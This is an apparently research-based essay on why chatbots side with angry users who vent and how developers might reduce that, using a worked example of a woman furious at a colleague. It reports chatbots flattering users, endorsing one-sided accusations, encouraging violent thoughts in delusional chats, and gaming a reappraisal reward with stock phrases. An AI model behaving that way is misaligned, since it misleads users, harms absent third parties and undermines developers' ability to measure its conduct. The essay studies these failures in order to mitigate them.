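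Asking for reassurance raised the rate of siding with the user by 22.4 percentage points on the statements and 15.3 points on the forum posts. Expressing distress lowered it by 0.8 points on the statements and raised it by 5.2 points on the forum posts. Different wordings of each line gave similar results. So Maya might get more agreement by writing "Tell me I'm right about this" than by writing that she is shaking. But the lines about distress mentioned pain, stress and feeling overwhelmed, and none expressed anger at another person. The models were also fairly small, and most were a generation or more behind the best.

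Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has better evidence about ordinary users. The company randomly sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

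In relationship conversations, one common pattern was for Claude to agree outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The reply about Tom gives the same kind of endorsement. However, Anthropic would probably class Maya's message as career advice, so the 25% figure may not apply to her.

Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when users objected to something it had said and 9% when they didn't. Users also objected more often in relationship conversations (21%) than elsewhere (15% on average). Anthropic thinks that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it less able to stay neutral under pressure. Alternatively, users may push back more when Claude has been harsh or wrong, and the grader may sometimes have mistaken a fair concession for a sycophantic one. The grader was a Claude model, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small part of its work.

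These figures are somewhat out of date. In a later test that started from conversations where earlier models had gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on this specific problem but says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from that training.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusion. In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot acknowledged the users' feelings in 59.6% of these cases but discouraged violence in only 16.7%. It encouraged the violent thoughts in 33.3%, although this figure appears as 17% in one passage of the paper.

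We can't tell from these numbers how chatbots usually treat angry people, because Moore and colleagues looked for cases that had gone badly, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. But the cases are an extreme example of the difference between validation and a safe reply. Acknowledging someone's rage can be a good start, and the chatbot usually did that in these cases, but it seldom went on to say that the person shouldn't hurt anyone.

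### Agreement without ratings

A chatbot can learn to agree with users without anyone rating agreeable replies higher. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took chatbot replies from real conversations and rewrote them to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, without ratings or a reward model. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week experiment with the sycophantic chatbot.)

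On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user had stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates mostly stayed about the same or fell, so the extra errors seem to come from the warmth rather than from retraining itself.

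Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the link comes from the human writing that language models learn from. People who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other, so training a model to sound kind may also make it less likely to contradict users. The rewriting may also have softened some corrections, despite the instruction to keep the content. Either way, a developer who wants a friendly chatbot could end up with an agreeable one even if raters didn't care about agreement.

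The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but it did not differ significantly from the usual gap when the user expressed anger. Those tests added a sentence about the user's mood to a factual question, which is very different from a complaint about Tom. The link between warmth and agreement is also avoidable, since soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated in GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts.

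Instructions can have a similar effect after training. Ibrahim and colleagues got weaker and less consistent versions of their result just by telling models to be warm. Companies also put instructions into their apps, and these may explain some of the findings in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). Klem and Peters compared four chatbots' consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use. They measured comforting language, indirect criticism, acceptance of the user's framing, and a tendency to tell each party to a conflict that they were not at fault.

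| Chatbot | Sycophantic through the app | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

The rates are high partly because the measures include gentle phrasing and comfort, which are often appropriate. But the differences between the app and the API also appear in the measures closest to endorsement. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, and it cleared both sides of a conflict 24.2 points more often. Clearing both sides would mean telling Maya that Tom was in the wrong, then telling Tom that Maya was. DeepSeek cleared both sides more often through the API (82.3% of conflicts) than in the app (43.0%).

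Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause. The app might add hidden instructions or send messages to a different version of the model. Most research on chatbot sycophancy uses APIs, so it may underestimate how often people like Maya get agreement from the app on their phone.

Apps can also remember their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving the same 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to the extra text.

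The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. When that conversation was about maths, science and coding, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no added text. A long personal conversation without any profile raised agreement by about two points, even if it was with a different user. Real memories are patchier than these invented profiles, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results probably overstate what happens in practice. But someone who complains to the same chatbot about the same colleague every week gives it much the same material as a profile would.

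### How the causes combine

Training could still be as important a cause as memory, even though the profile experiment produced a larger effect than the rubric experiment. The rubric experiment briefly trained one small model. Companies train much larger models for much longer, and the growing gap in the experiment suggests that duration matters. Neither experiment used votes from real users, so they can't show how much of today's chatbots' agreement comes from thumbs-up clicks.

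These causes can also add to each other. In the formula, training multiplies the original model's odds, so training on votes can't create a habit from nothing. With a beta of 0.5, the Chatbot Arena preference would raise a starting share of 30% to 53%, but it would raise 10% only to 22%. The starting share depends on the text the model first learned from and on the replies it then learned to imitate, including how warm they were. The app's instructions and the user's profile then act on whatever habit the model has after training. A company could therefore stop using thumbs-up data and still have a chatbot that takes Maya's side, especially if it already has a lot of information about Tom.

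## Writing emotion-regulation norms into reward models and constitutions

Developers can change the ratings they collect, how they turn ratings into scores, the training itself or the written principles behind it. One experiment trained a model to consider the other people in a conflict. This made the model less than half as likely to side with users who were in the wrong, but more likely to blame people who had done nothing wrong. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these changes leaves angry users calmer a week later.

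### Better ratings

The easiest change is to keep the existing votes but count some more than others. A developer could use labels like those in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit to identify replies that agree with invalid claims, then give extra weight to votes against those replies. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters choose a reply that agrees with someone who is wrong, and 400 choose one that doesn't. Under the formula from the previous section, with a beta of 0.5, training on these votes would raise the share of replies that agree from 30% to 49%. If the developer counts each of the 400 votes one and a half times, the two sides balance and the share stays at 30%. Counting them twice lowers it to 19%.

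This works only if someone can tell which claims are invalid. Maya's claim about Tom is unverifiable, so the new weights wouldn't affect votes on it. A developer could instead label the replies and give less weight to votes for those that present an unverifiable claim as fact. But someone would then have to recognize when a reply endorses a claim, which ordinary raters do badly.

In Chi and colleagues' study, ordinary raters scoring the same reply barely agreed about endorsement (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement) and agreed somewhat more about soothing (0.29). Two language models each matched the average endorsement scores of two counselling-trained annotators better (0.63 and 0.65) than the average of the ordinary raters did (0.41). A company could therefore pay experts to score a sample of replies, check a language model against those scores and use the model to label the rest. However,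 the comparison with the trained annotators covered only about 60 replies, and a language model may share blind spots with the model whose replies it is scoring.

OpenAI already uses experts for more serious cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT, and this led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the work focused on emergencies such as psychosis and mania, on self-harm and suicide, and on emotional reliance on AI, so it probably didn't cover a furious message about a colleague.

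Companies could also ask willing users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position*. Developers would use the answers to evaluate models at first, and to train them once the measures had proved reliable. As the Belgian film experiment suggested, companies should ask users how much the event still bothers them, not how helpful the conversation was.

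Collecting enough delayed answers would also be difficult. By Bushman's calculation, detecting a small difference between two kinds of reply would take about 800 answers. That would settle one question about how to reply, whereas a reward model has to learn from many thousands of comparisons. The people who answer may differ from those who don't. Someone who has forgotten the argument might ignore the survey, and so might someone who blames the chatbot for making it worse.

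### Separate scores for separate behaviours

Both sympathy and agreement can raise a reply's score if a reward model gives it a single score for being "supportive", as happened under the badly worded rubric for supportiveness. Chi and colleagues recommend treating soothing, reframing and endorsement as separate targets, so that developers can keep sympathy while limiting agreement.

Their scoring guide first asks whether each behaviour appears in a reply and then, if it does, how strong it is, from 1 to 4. This separates raters who miss a behaviour from raters who notice it but consider it mild. A shorter rubric for angry messages might look like this:

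| Behaviour | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Validation (0 to 2) | 1 point for acknowledging the feeling, or 2 for connecting it to something the user described |
| Endorsement (0 to 3) | 1 point for each of these: stating a guess about causes or motives as fact, condemning an absent person because of that guess, encouraging an action that could harm that person |
| Reappraisal (0 to 2) | 1 point for offering another way to see the event, or 2 if it also fits the details the user gave and the user can check it |

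The total is validation plus reappraisal minus endorsement. The three replies to Maya would score as follows:

| Reply | Validation | Endorsement | Reappraisal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sympathises | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Says Tom did it on purpose | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Asks about the merged slides | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

All three replies open with the same words, so they get the same score for validation. The endorsing reply loses one point each for "He knew exactly what he was doing", "People like that" and "Send it". The reappraising reply gets both extra points because Maya herself mentioned the merged slides and can ask Tom about them.

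The weights matter as much as the categories. If validation could earn up to 6 points, a gushing reply that told Maya to send the email could score 3 (6 for validation minus 3 for endorsement) and beat the plain sympathetic one. Anderson and colleagues suggest setting explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement. Here, that could mean rejecting any reply with two or more points for endorsement, however warm it is.

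The rubric also has gaps. A reply that sympathised and suggested saving the email as a draft until morning would score only 2, the same as sympathy alone, though it might be the most useful reply to Maya at eleven at night. The man whose landlord has admitted keeping his deposit doesn't need another way to see what happened, so the reappraisal score shouldn't apply to him. A reply wouldn't lose a point for telling him that the landlord behaved badly, because the landlord's admission means this isn't a guess.

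Chi and colleagues also suggest a check that runs after a chatbot writes its reply. If the check found strong endorsement, the chatbot would add some reframing where appropriate. They have not tested whether this works or whether users would still feel supported.

### Giving the other people a veto

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, start from the idea that chatbots take the user's side partly because training ignores everyone else whom the advice affects. Their method, PlurPO, makes the model imagine those people and learn from their objections. It needs no human ratings, and works like this:

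1. **Identify the stakeholders.** A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant. For Maya, these might be Tom, their manager and the colleagues who would get her email.
2. **Sample replies.** The model writes ten replies. It answers some as usual, writes others from a stakeholder's perspective, and bases the rest on a version of the message that it has rewritten from someone else's point of view. Without this variety, nearly all the replies might agree with the user.
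3. **Simulate vetoes.** The frozen copy labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays each stakeholder in turn, as well as the user, and decides whether that person could accept the reply's stance.
4. **Build pairs.** Each pair contains a reply that everyone accepted and a reply that at least one person vetoed. The accepted reply counts as the preferred one.
5. **Train on the pairs.** The model learns from them through a variant of direct preference optimization. The whole cycle then runs again, three times in total for the main model.

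Tom would presumably veto "He knew exactly what he was doing", and Maya would veto a reply that told her she was overreacting. Perhaps neither would veto the question about the slides. Stakeholders can only veto replies, not vote for a favourite, so three people who side with Tom can't outvote Maya.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PlurPO on four small open models from different families. On forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models cleared the writer in 75.0% of cases before training and 34.1% after. They endorsed statements of intent to cause harm in 34.4% of cases before training and 3.4% after. When each side of a conflict told its story, the models cleared both sides in 62.9% of cases before training and 26.6% after.

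On the forum posts, the main test model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, also blamed innocent writers more often after PlurPO than under the alternatives the researchers tried, though its verdicts matched the forum's better overall. When both sides told their story, it blamed both about as often as it cleared both, so its mistakes on that test didn't lean towards criticising users.

Simpler methods did less well. This table shows how often versions of Qwen3-8B endorsed the user, among replies that took an explicit position:

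| Version | General advice (human replies: 49.6%) | Intended harm (target: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Prompted to consider stakeholders | 68.1% | 12.7% |
| Trained to match the stance of human replies, or to criticise intended harm | 89.4% | 8.4% |
| Trained on its own preferences, without stakeholders | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| PlurPO | 48.6% | 2.8% |

A one-sentence prompt removed most of the endorsement of harmful plans but helped much less with general advice. Better labels may not be enough either. By the end of training, the model trained to match people's stance ranked the replies correctly in essentially every training pair, yet it endorsed users no less than before on new advice questions.

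The percentages are easy to misread because they leave out replies that took no explicit position. Out of about 1,000 general questions, the untrained model openly endorsed the user in about 95 replies and openly criticised the user in 20. After PlurPO, open endorsements rose to about 137, while open criticisms rose about sevenfold, to 145. Most of the other replies endorsed the user implicitly, for example by building advice on what the user planned to do. Implicit endorsements fell from about 85% of all replies before training to 66% after it, compared with about half of human replies.

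The result for harmful plans is more reliable. Open endorsement fell from about 80 to 24 replies per 1,000, and open criticism rose from about 73 to 831.

The grader also failed to separate validation cleanly from endorsement. Under its instructions, "your feelings are valid" is not endorsement on its own, but "you're right to be upset" is an example of taking the user's side. "Of course you're furious" could fall into either category.

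To get this close match with human advice, the researchers used a separate set of questions to adjust the method until the model endorsed users about as often as people did. In the main run, its endorsement rate fell from 83% after the first cycle to 70% after the second and 45% after the third. The researchers suspect that further training would lower it more, since a reply that satisfies imaginary stakeholders is only a rough substitute for a reasonable one.

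PlurPO does nothing to keep replies sympathetic, because the stakeholders judge only whether a reply endorses or criticises the user. In one test, a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend. The trained model replied that this was a betrayal of trust and that the user had a responsibility to talk to her honestly. That seems fair, but Maya might stop reading a reply in the same tone. A developer could add a separate score for validation, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not try this.

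Some trained models even began to answer as one of the stakeholders and describe their own hurt feelings. This happened in 26.7% of Qwen3-8B's replies to harmful plans, until an extra round of training cut it to 4.9%. (Maya is unlikely to want a reply from Tom.)

PlurPO also needs adjusting for each model. In the first attempt on Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated stakeholders vetoed every reply, which left nothing to train on. But training pairs made with Qwen3-8B also worked for a version four times its size, so a company might not have to run the compute-heavy simulations on its largest model.

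### Principles from psychologists

Written principles can also guide how a model reappraises. In 2024, Hongli Zhan and colleagues developed RESORT, a set of constitutions for reappraisal written by clinical psychologists with doctorates. Each covers a different dimension of how people judge a situation, such as who is responsible for it. The researchers put these constitutions in the model's prompt to guide its replies without retraining it.

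Psychologists can't write new principles for every message. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) has a model write them instead. Given Maya's message, the model would draft principles for answering it, perhaps including one about not assuming that Tom meant to take the credit. A critic model then scores the draft from 1 to 5 and explains what is wrong with it. The first model revises the principles until they score at least 4 or it reaches the limit of four rounds. It then drafts a reply, which the critic judges against those principles in the same way.

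The researchers tested SPRI on 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support. GPT-4 scored the replies on empathy and on adherence to the psychologists' constitutions. Giving a model those constitutions raised adherence scores by an average of 11.3% compared with simply asking it to help the person reappraise their situation. SPRI raised adherence scores by 6.1% and empathy scores by 8.4%.

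Zhan and colleagues describe SPRI as performing on a par with the psychologists' principles. That seems generous, since SPRI produced only about half as much improvement on the main measure, and it was given one of the psychologists' constitutions as an example. It did better than asking a model to improve its own reappraisal six times without any principles. On average, those revisions followed the constitutions less well than a single attempt.

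GPT-4's scores show how closely a reply follows psychologists' advice, but not whether it would make anyone less angry. Thirty posts also can't cover many kinds of grievance.

SPRI may be more useful for scoring replies than for writing them. In another test, it generated a separate rubric for each task, and AI judges using these rubrics agreed with human ratings about as well as judges using human-written ones. For angry messages, such a system could score replies on reappraisal for Maya but not for the man with the dishonest landlord.

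### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Companies' own documents deal with these questions more broadly. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave. They ask Claude to consider users' immediate wants and ultimate goals, respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term wellbeing.

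Askell and colleagues write that concern for wellbeing means Claude should avoid sycophancy and shouldn't encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues also describe flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

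These passages give Claude reasons not to flatter Maya or lecture her, but they allow many replies in between. They don't mention venting, and they provide little guidance about Tom. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid broader harms and consider the wellbeing of people it isn't acting for, but the examples given are participants in the conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. Elsewhere, Anthropic comes closer to Maya's case when it lists excessively confident verdicts as an example of the sycophancy Claude should avoid.

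Anthropic has reason to avoid very specific rules because they could teach Claude unintended lessons about itself. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. If Claude had to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A rule to always offer angry users another perspective could have a similar effect. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to explain their reasons and let Claude use judgement, but they accept that this makes its behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

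OpenAI's Model Spec has more specific rules on some of these subjects. The February 2025 version includes "Don't be sycophantic" and "Support users in mental health discussions", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It also says the assistant may "politely push back" when a request goes against the user's best interests, according to *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026). These rules cover agreement and mental health, but none is specifically about venting.

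OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and on appropriate relationships with teenagers. The guidance on premises could help a chatbot respond to Maya's belief that Tom acted on purpose, but none of the announced changes concerns venting.

The companies also treat autonomy differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Anthropic wants Claude's help to come from care for the user's overall flourishing. Both approaches could produce the same reply to Maya, but the replies might differ if she asked the chatbot to simply agree with her.

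A written rule may also have little effect if training rewards responses that break it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered people.

A short principle could still help in cases like Maya's. The one suggested earlier was to acknowledge the feeling without guessing at absent people's motives. It could also include a reason, as Anthropic prefers ("You have heard only one side"), and a condition ("Offer another view if what you know leaves room for one"). The condition would probably be the hardest part for an AI judge to check, because the judge would have to decide whether the facts left room for another view.

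### Training for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained for people's long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

The paper describes three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain is a score for behaviours in each reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another perspective or keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. The sample rubric above is one example. Researchers would have to check that high scores predict better outcomes.

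A more expensive option is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from the part that has already happened. Developers could then reward each reply according to how much it changes the prediction:

credit for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that Maya will be over the presentation in a week. After the chatbot asks about the merged slides and she answers, the prediction rises to 50%, so the question earns a credit of 0.2. If the prediction resets to zero at the end of the conversation, the credits add up to minus the first prediction (−0.3), whatever the chatbot wrote. The credits therefore help the chatbot learn which replies were useful, while the real outcome still determines which conversation gets the highest total reward.

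But someone has to follow up to find out the real outcome. If a company skipped this step and used the predictions as the reward, the chatbot could learn to hold conversations that get good predictions without leading to good outcomes.

The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole conversations directly and favouring those that people regret less or that leave them with a clearer view of their situation. Developers would have to wait for these outcomes, but they wouldn't need to work out how much each reply contributed to them.

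Anderson and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that measuring wellbeing over time is too unreliable and intrusive. They agree that it is difficult and say companies should collect as little data as possible, with users' consent. But they point out that engagement and other short-term measures already shape people's lives without anyone checking the effects. Another objection is that companies could just redesign their apps. They answer that a model trained for approval would keep working against the new design. They also discuss whether such a mode would be paternalistic, a question covered in the next section.

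Their case for better measurement is convincing, but an optional mode may not reach the people who need it most. When people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues could choose between sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, more than half chose the sycophantic one. Maya probably won't turn on a coach at eleven at night, though she might have turned it on during a calmer day and left it on.

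General measures of wellbeing may also be too crude here. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but one conversation about some slides will hardly affect how satisfied Maya is with her life. They also recommend measuring outcomes specific to the problem, which would work better. Their paper argues for building a wellbeing mode but does not test whether one improves anybody's wellbeing.

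### How a chatbot could game a reappraisal reward

Rewarding reappraisal could go wrong in much the same way as rewarding approval. The sample rubric gives a point for any new way of seeing an event, and "Maybe he was having a bad day" fits almost any grievance. A chatbot that adds this sentence to every reply will earn the point every time, but users will soon recognise the formula and skip it.

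Chatbots already have similar habits when they sympathise. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, which is now more than a generation old. GPT-5 ranked second on tests of skills such as recognising and predicting emotions, but in open conversation it ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Models that recognised emotions well often fell back on repeated affirmations and menus of options. In English, GPT-5 ranked second for regulating emotion but last for sounding natural.

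Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to imitate the language of empathy, but comparing finished models can't show whether training was the cause. They also found that models tended to mistake restrained anger for hurt. In one example, a senior employee called a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior colleague asked, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models identified the junior colleague's emotion as grievance instead of dislike or dissatisfaction. A chatbot that makes this mistake might comfort someone who is preparing for a confrontation.

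A chatbot could also earn the reward by suggesting an innocent explanation when none is plausible. Even if Tom had removed Maya's name from three presentations, the chatbot could say "There may be two sides to this" and get a point for reappraisal.

Rewarding neutrality wouldn't solve this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to avoid taking a position, and 96% of its replies to statements of intended harm were neutral. The model told the user who had cheated that their feelings were valid and did not discuss the cheating. It also accepted users' framing of events more often than the PlurPO version did.

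A response can also present endorsement as reappraisal, which is harder to spot. "Try to see this as proof that you're the only honest person in that office" offers Maya a new way to look at what happened and may even cheer her up, but it still assumes that Tom is guilty and implies that everyone else in the office is dishonest too. An AI judge scoring only reappraisal might give it full marks, so the endorsement score has to apply to the reframing as well.

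Developers could look for these problems with pairs of messages that differ in one important fact. For example, Maya's message could say in one version that Tom merged the slides in a hurry, and in the other that he has admitted deleting her name. A good chatbot would suggest an accident only in the first version. Developers could also count how often the same explanation appears in replies to unrelated grievances.

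Developers should keep at least one measure of success out of the training, such as how much an event still bothers people a week later. If scores for reappraisal keep rising but people's recovery stops getting faster, the chatbot is probably learning to satisfy the rubric, and further training on that rubric could make its replies worse.

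## Helping angry users without paternalism

Someone who writes "I just want to vent" has said what she wants, and a chatbot that responds by suggesting other points of view is ignoring her request. That may be justified if she is about to hurt somebody or is trying to calm down in a way that won't work. But she may only want company, and she may be right to be angry. A chatbot usually can't tell from one message which of these is true, so it needs to reply in a way that does little harm if it guesses wrong.

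### What counts as paternalism

*Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she hasn't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for her.

Offering Maya another explanation for the slides barely meets the first condition, since she can ignore it. Dworkin's clearer cases of interference include lying and withholding information someone has a right to. A developer would have more trouble defending a chatbot trained to keep bringing users back to the other person's point of view while telling them it was only listening.

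Under the third condition, the chatbot isn't being paternalistic if its reason for not encouraging Maya to send the email is Tom's welfare rather than hers, however annoying she finds it.

People who accept some paternalism disagree about how far it should go. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody there can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

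Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist will interfere when someone's choice of means is likely to defeat her own ends, as when a driver who cares more about safety than convenience doesn't wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist will also override the ends themselves, and make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers to feel the wind in his hair. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* similarly distinguishes judging people mistaken by their own standards, including those of their ideal selves, from judging them mistaken by someone else's.

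A user who says "I just want to vent" may want to vent for its own sake or as a means to something else. If Maya wants to be calmer by morning and thinks venting will help, she has chosen a doubtful method, and suggesting a better one is weak paternalism at most. If she wants somebody to know what happened to her, then venting is what she wants, and pressing her to try reappraisal replaces her goal with the developer's. She may want both, and at eleven at night she may not have thought about it.

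She may also choose differently tomorrow. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism suits a conversation well. When people aren't acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must then respect a voluntary choice. A soft paternalist could ask her to leave the email in her drafts overnight, but couldn't keep arguing in the morning if she still wanted to send it. Tom's interests might justify another try.

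### Why users might be right to refuse

Maya knows how Tom usually behaves and what her manager is like. The chatbot has one message to go on.

She may also have chosen a chatbot because she didn't want to deal with anyone's reaction. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%). Someone avoiding judgement won't be pleased if the chatbot starts correcting her. Company is also worth having even when it doesn't help someone recover. In the Belgian film experiment, sympathy made people less lonely for a while, and a person could reasonably want that.

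*Rewriting the Self* found that AI reframing can make people's accounts of their troubles feel less like their own. GPT-4o rewrote 28 people's accounts of a stressful experience, keeping the first person. On five-point scales, participants rated the new text 0.61 points closer to the person they wanted to be, but 1.29 points less true to who they were now. Their sense of owning the text fell by 1.93 points. One complained that the rewrite had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another, who couldn't visit his family because of his visa, called a suggestion about finding ways to stay connected "empty talk". A third compared the experience to ranting to a friend who tries to make you look on the bright side, which sometimes helps and sometimes "just feels patronizing".

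The software wrote in the first person, as if it were the participant, and this was part of the problem. Several participants said they would have accepted the same ideas more easily from a separate voice. A chatbot that asks Maya whether the names could have dropped out is a separate voice, so these figures probably overstate what she would lose.

### Whether anger can be right and still do harm

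Most of the research on venting treats anger as something to reduce. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, argues that this leaves out the question of whether the anger is fitting. She begins with a 1965 debate at Cambridge between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley granted that America had treated its black citizens terribly, but warned that their anger would only make things worse for them. Srinivasan is willing to suppose that such warnings are accurate, but replies that anger can be a fitting response to a wrong whatever its effects.

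One of her examples is an unfaithful lover who says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". The lover may be right, but the reply doesn't address the complaint and gives the other person a new reason to be angry.

Srinivasan considers anger apt only if it concerns a real moral violation. The angry person must also know about the violation and be angry because of it and in proportion to it. She compares apt anger to appreciating beauty. A person who always acted correctly but felt nothing about injustice would seem to be missing something. Getting angry is also a way of calling on other people to recognise the wrong.

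Srinivasan calls it affective injustice when victims of injustice have to choose between apt anger and improving their own position. She accepts that giving up the anger may be worthwhile, but she considers it a sacrifice, and she thinks those who recommend it have to explain why prudence should come first. She is also uneasy about telling people to stay angry, because that can mean using them for a cause.

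Martha Nussbaum takes the opposite view in *Transitional Anger* (2015), where she argues that anger is irrational because it rests on either magical thinking or bad values. According to Thomason's review of Nussbaum's later book, *Anger and Forgiveness*, the magical thinking is the idea that hurting the offender will cancel one's own pain, and the bad values are those of people who are preoccupied with status and want to bring the offender down. Nussbaum makes an exception for a rare state she calls Transition-Anger, whose whole content is "How outrageous! Something must be done about this".

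Srinivasan answers that ordinary anger often involves no wish for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain the betrayal caused, which is different from wanting the friend to be injured. That seems right, and it suggests that Nussbaum's exception is less rare than she thinks.

The two philosophers might largely agree on what Maya should do. Emailing the whole department about Tom's character looks like the status-seeking that Nussbaum criticises. A message asking the manager to credit the forecast properly would fit what she calls Transition-Anger. Srinivasan could recommend the same message and add that Maya needn't stop being angry to write it.

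Srinivasan's account also makes the facts more important. If someone had good reason to believe she was wronged but wasn't, Srinivasan would excuse her anger but wouldn't call it apt. So a chatbot can suggest that Maya ask Tom about the slides, because the answer bears on whether he wronged her. It doesn't have to mention calming down. It should avoid telling her that staying angry will only make her feel worse, which is a kinder version of the unfaithful lover's reply.

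### What anger is good for

Anger also has uses. Lench, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Anger has benefits for attaining goals*, tested whether it helps people with difficult tasks. In several of the experiments, students first looked at pictures that made them angry or put them in another mood. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *New psychology research reveals how a negative emotion can help you succeed*, reports that among 233 students, the angry ones solved more hard anagrams than those who had seen neutral pictures, and spent longer trying. In a skiing video game, angry players did better on a challenging slalom course but no better on a simple jump.

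The researchers also questioned 1,405 people before the 2016 or 2020 US presidential election. Those who expected to be angrier if the other candidate won were more likely to vote, even after the researchers accounted for fear.

But angry students also cheated more when they could win prizes by misreporting their scores. In most of the laboratory experiments, the anger had nothing to do with the task. It seems to have made people try harder to get what they wanted, even by cheating. Maya could put that energy into gathering her drafts for the manager or into the email. Clinton voters who reappraised Trump's victory took less political action, which is some reason to talk with Maya about what to do with her anger rather than try to reduce it.

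Showing anger can also help in negotiations. Fortune (2023) mentions older research in which visibly angry negotiators did better. The effect depends partly on culture, though. In a 2010 study by Adam, Shirako and Maddux, European American negotiators made larger concessions to an angry counterpart, while Asian and Asian American negotiators made smaller ones. A chatbot's advice to show anger may therefore be good or terrible, depending on who the user is negotiating with.

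People also differ in how openly they express anger. Where open anger is a serious breach of manners, "I was a little surprised not to see my name" may be a furious message. Lv and colleagues found that language models tended to mistake restrained anger for hurt, so a chatbot could easily comfort the sender when she wanted help confronting someone. It would do better to ask her which she wants.

### Why leaving people alone isn't neutral

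One reason to steer angry users is that people mistake relief for recovery, so they can sincerely ask for a conversation that won't do what they hope. Another is that venting may harm other people. Tom, for example, isn't in the chat, so he can't object to what Maya or the chatbot decides about him.

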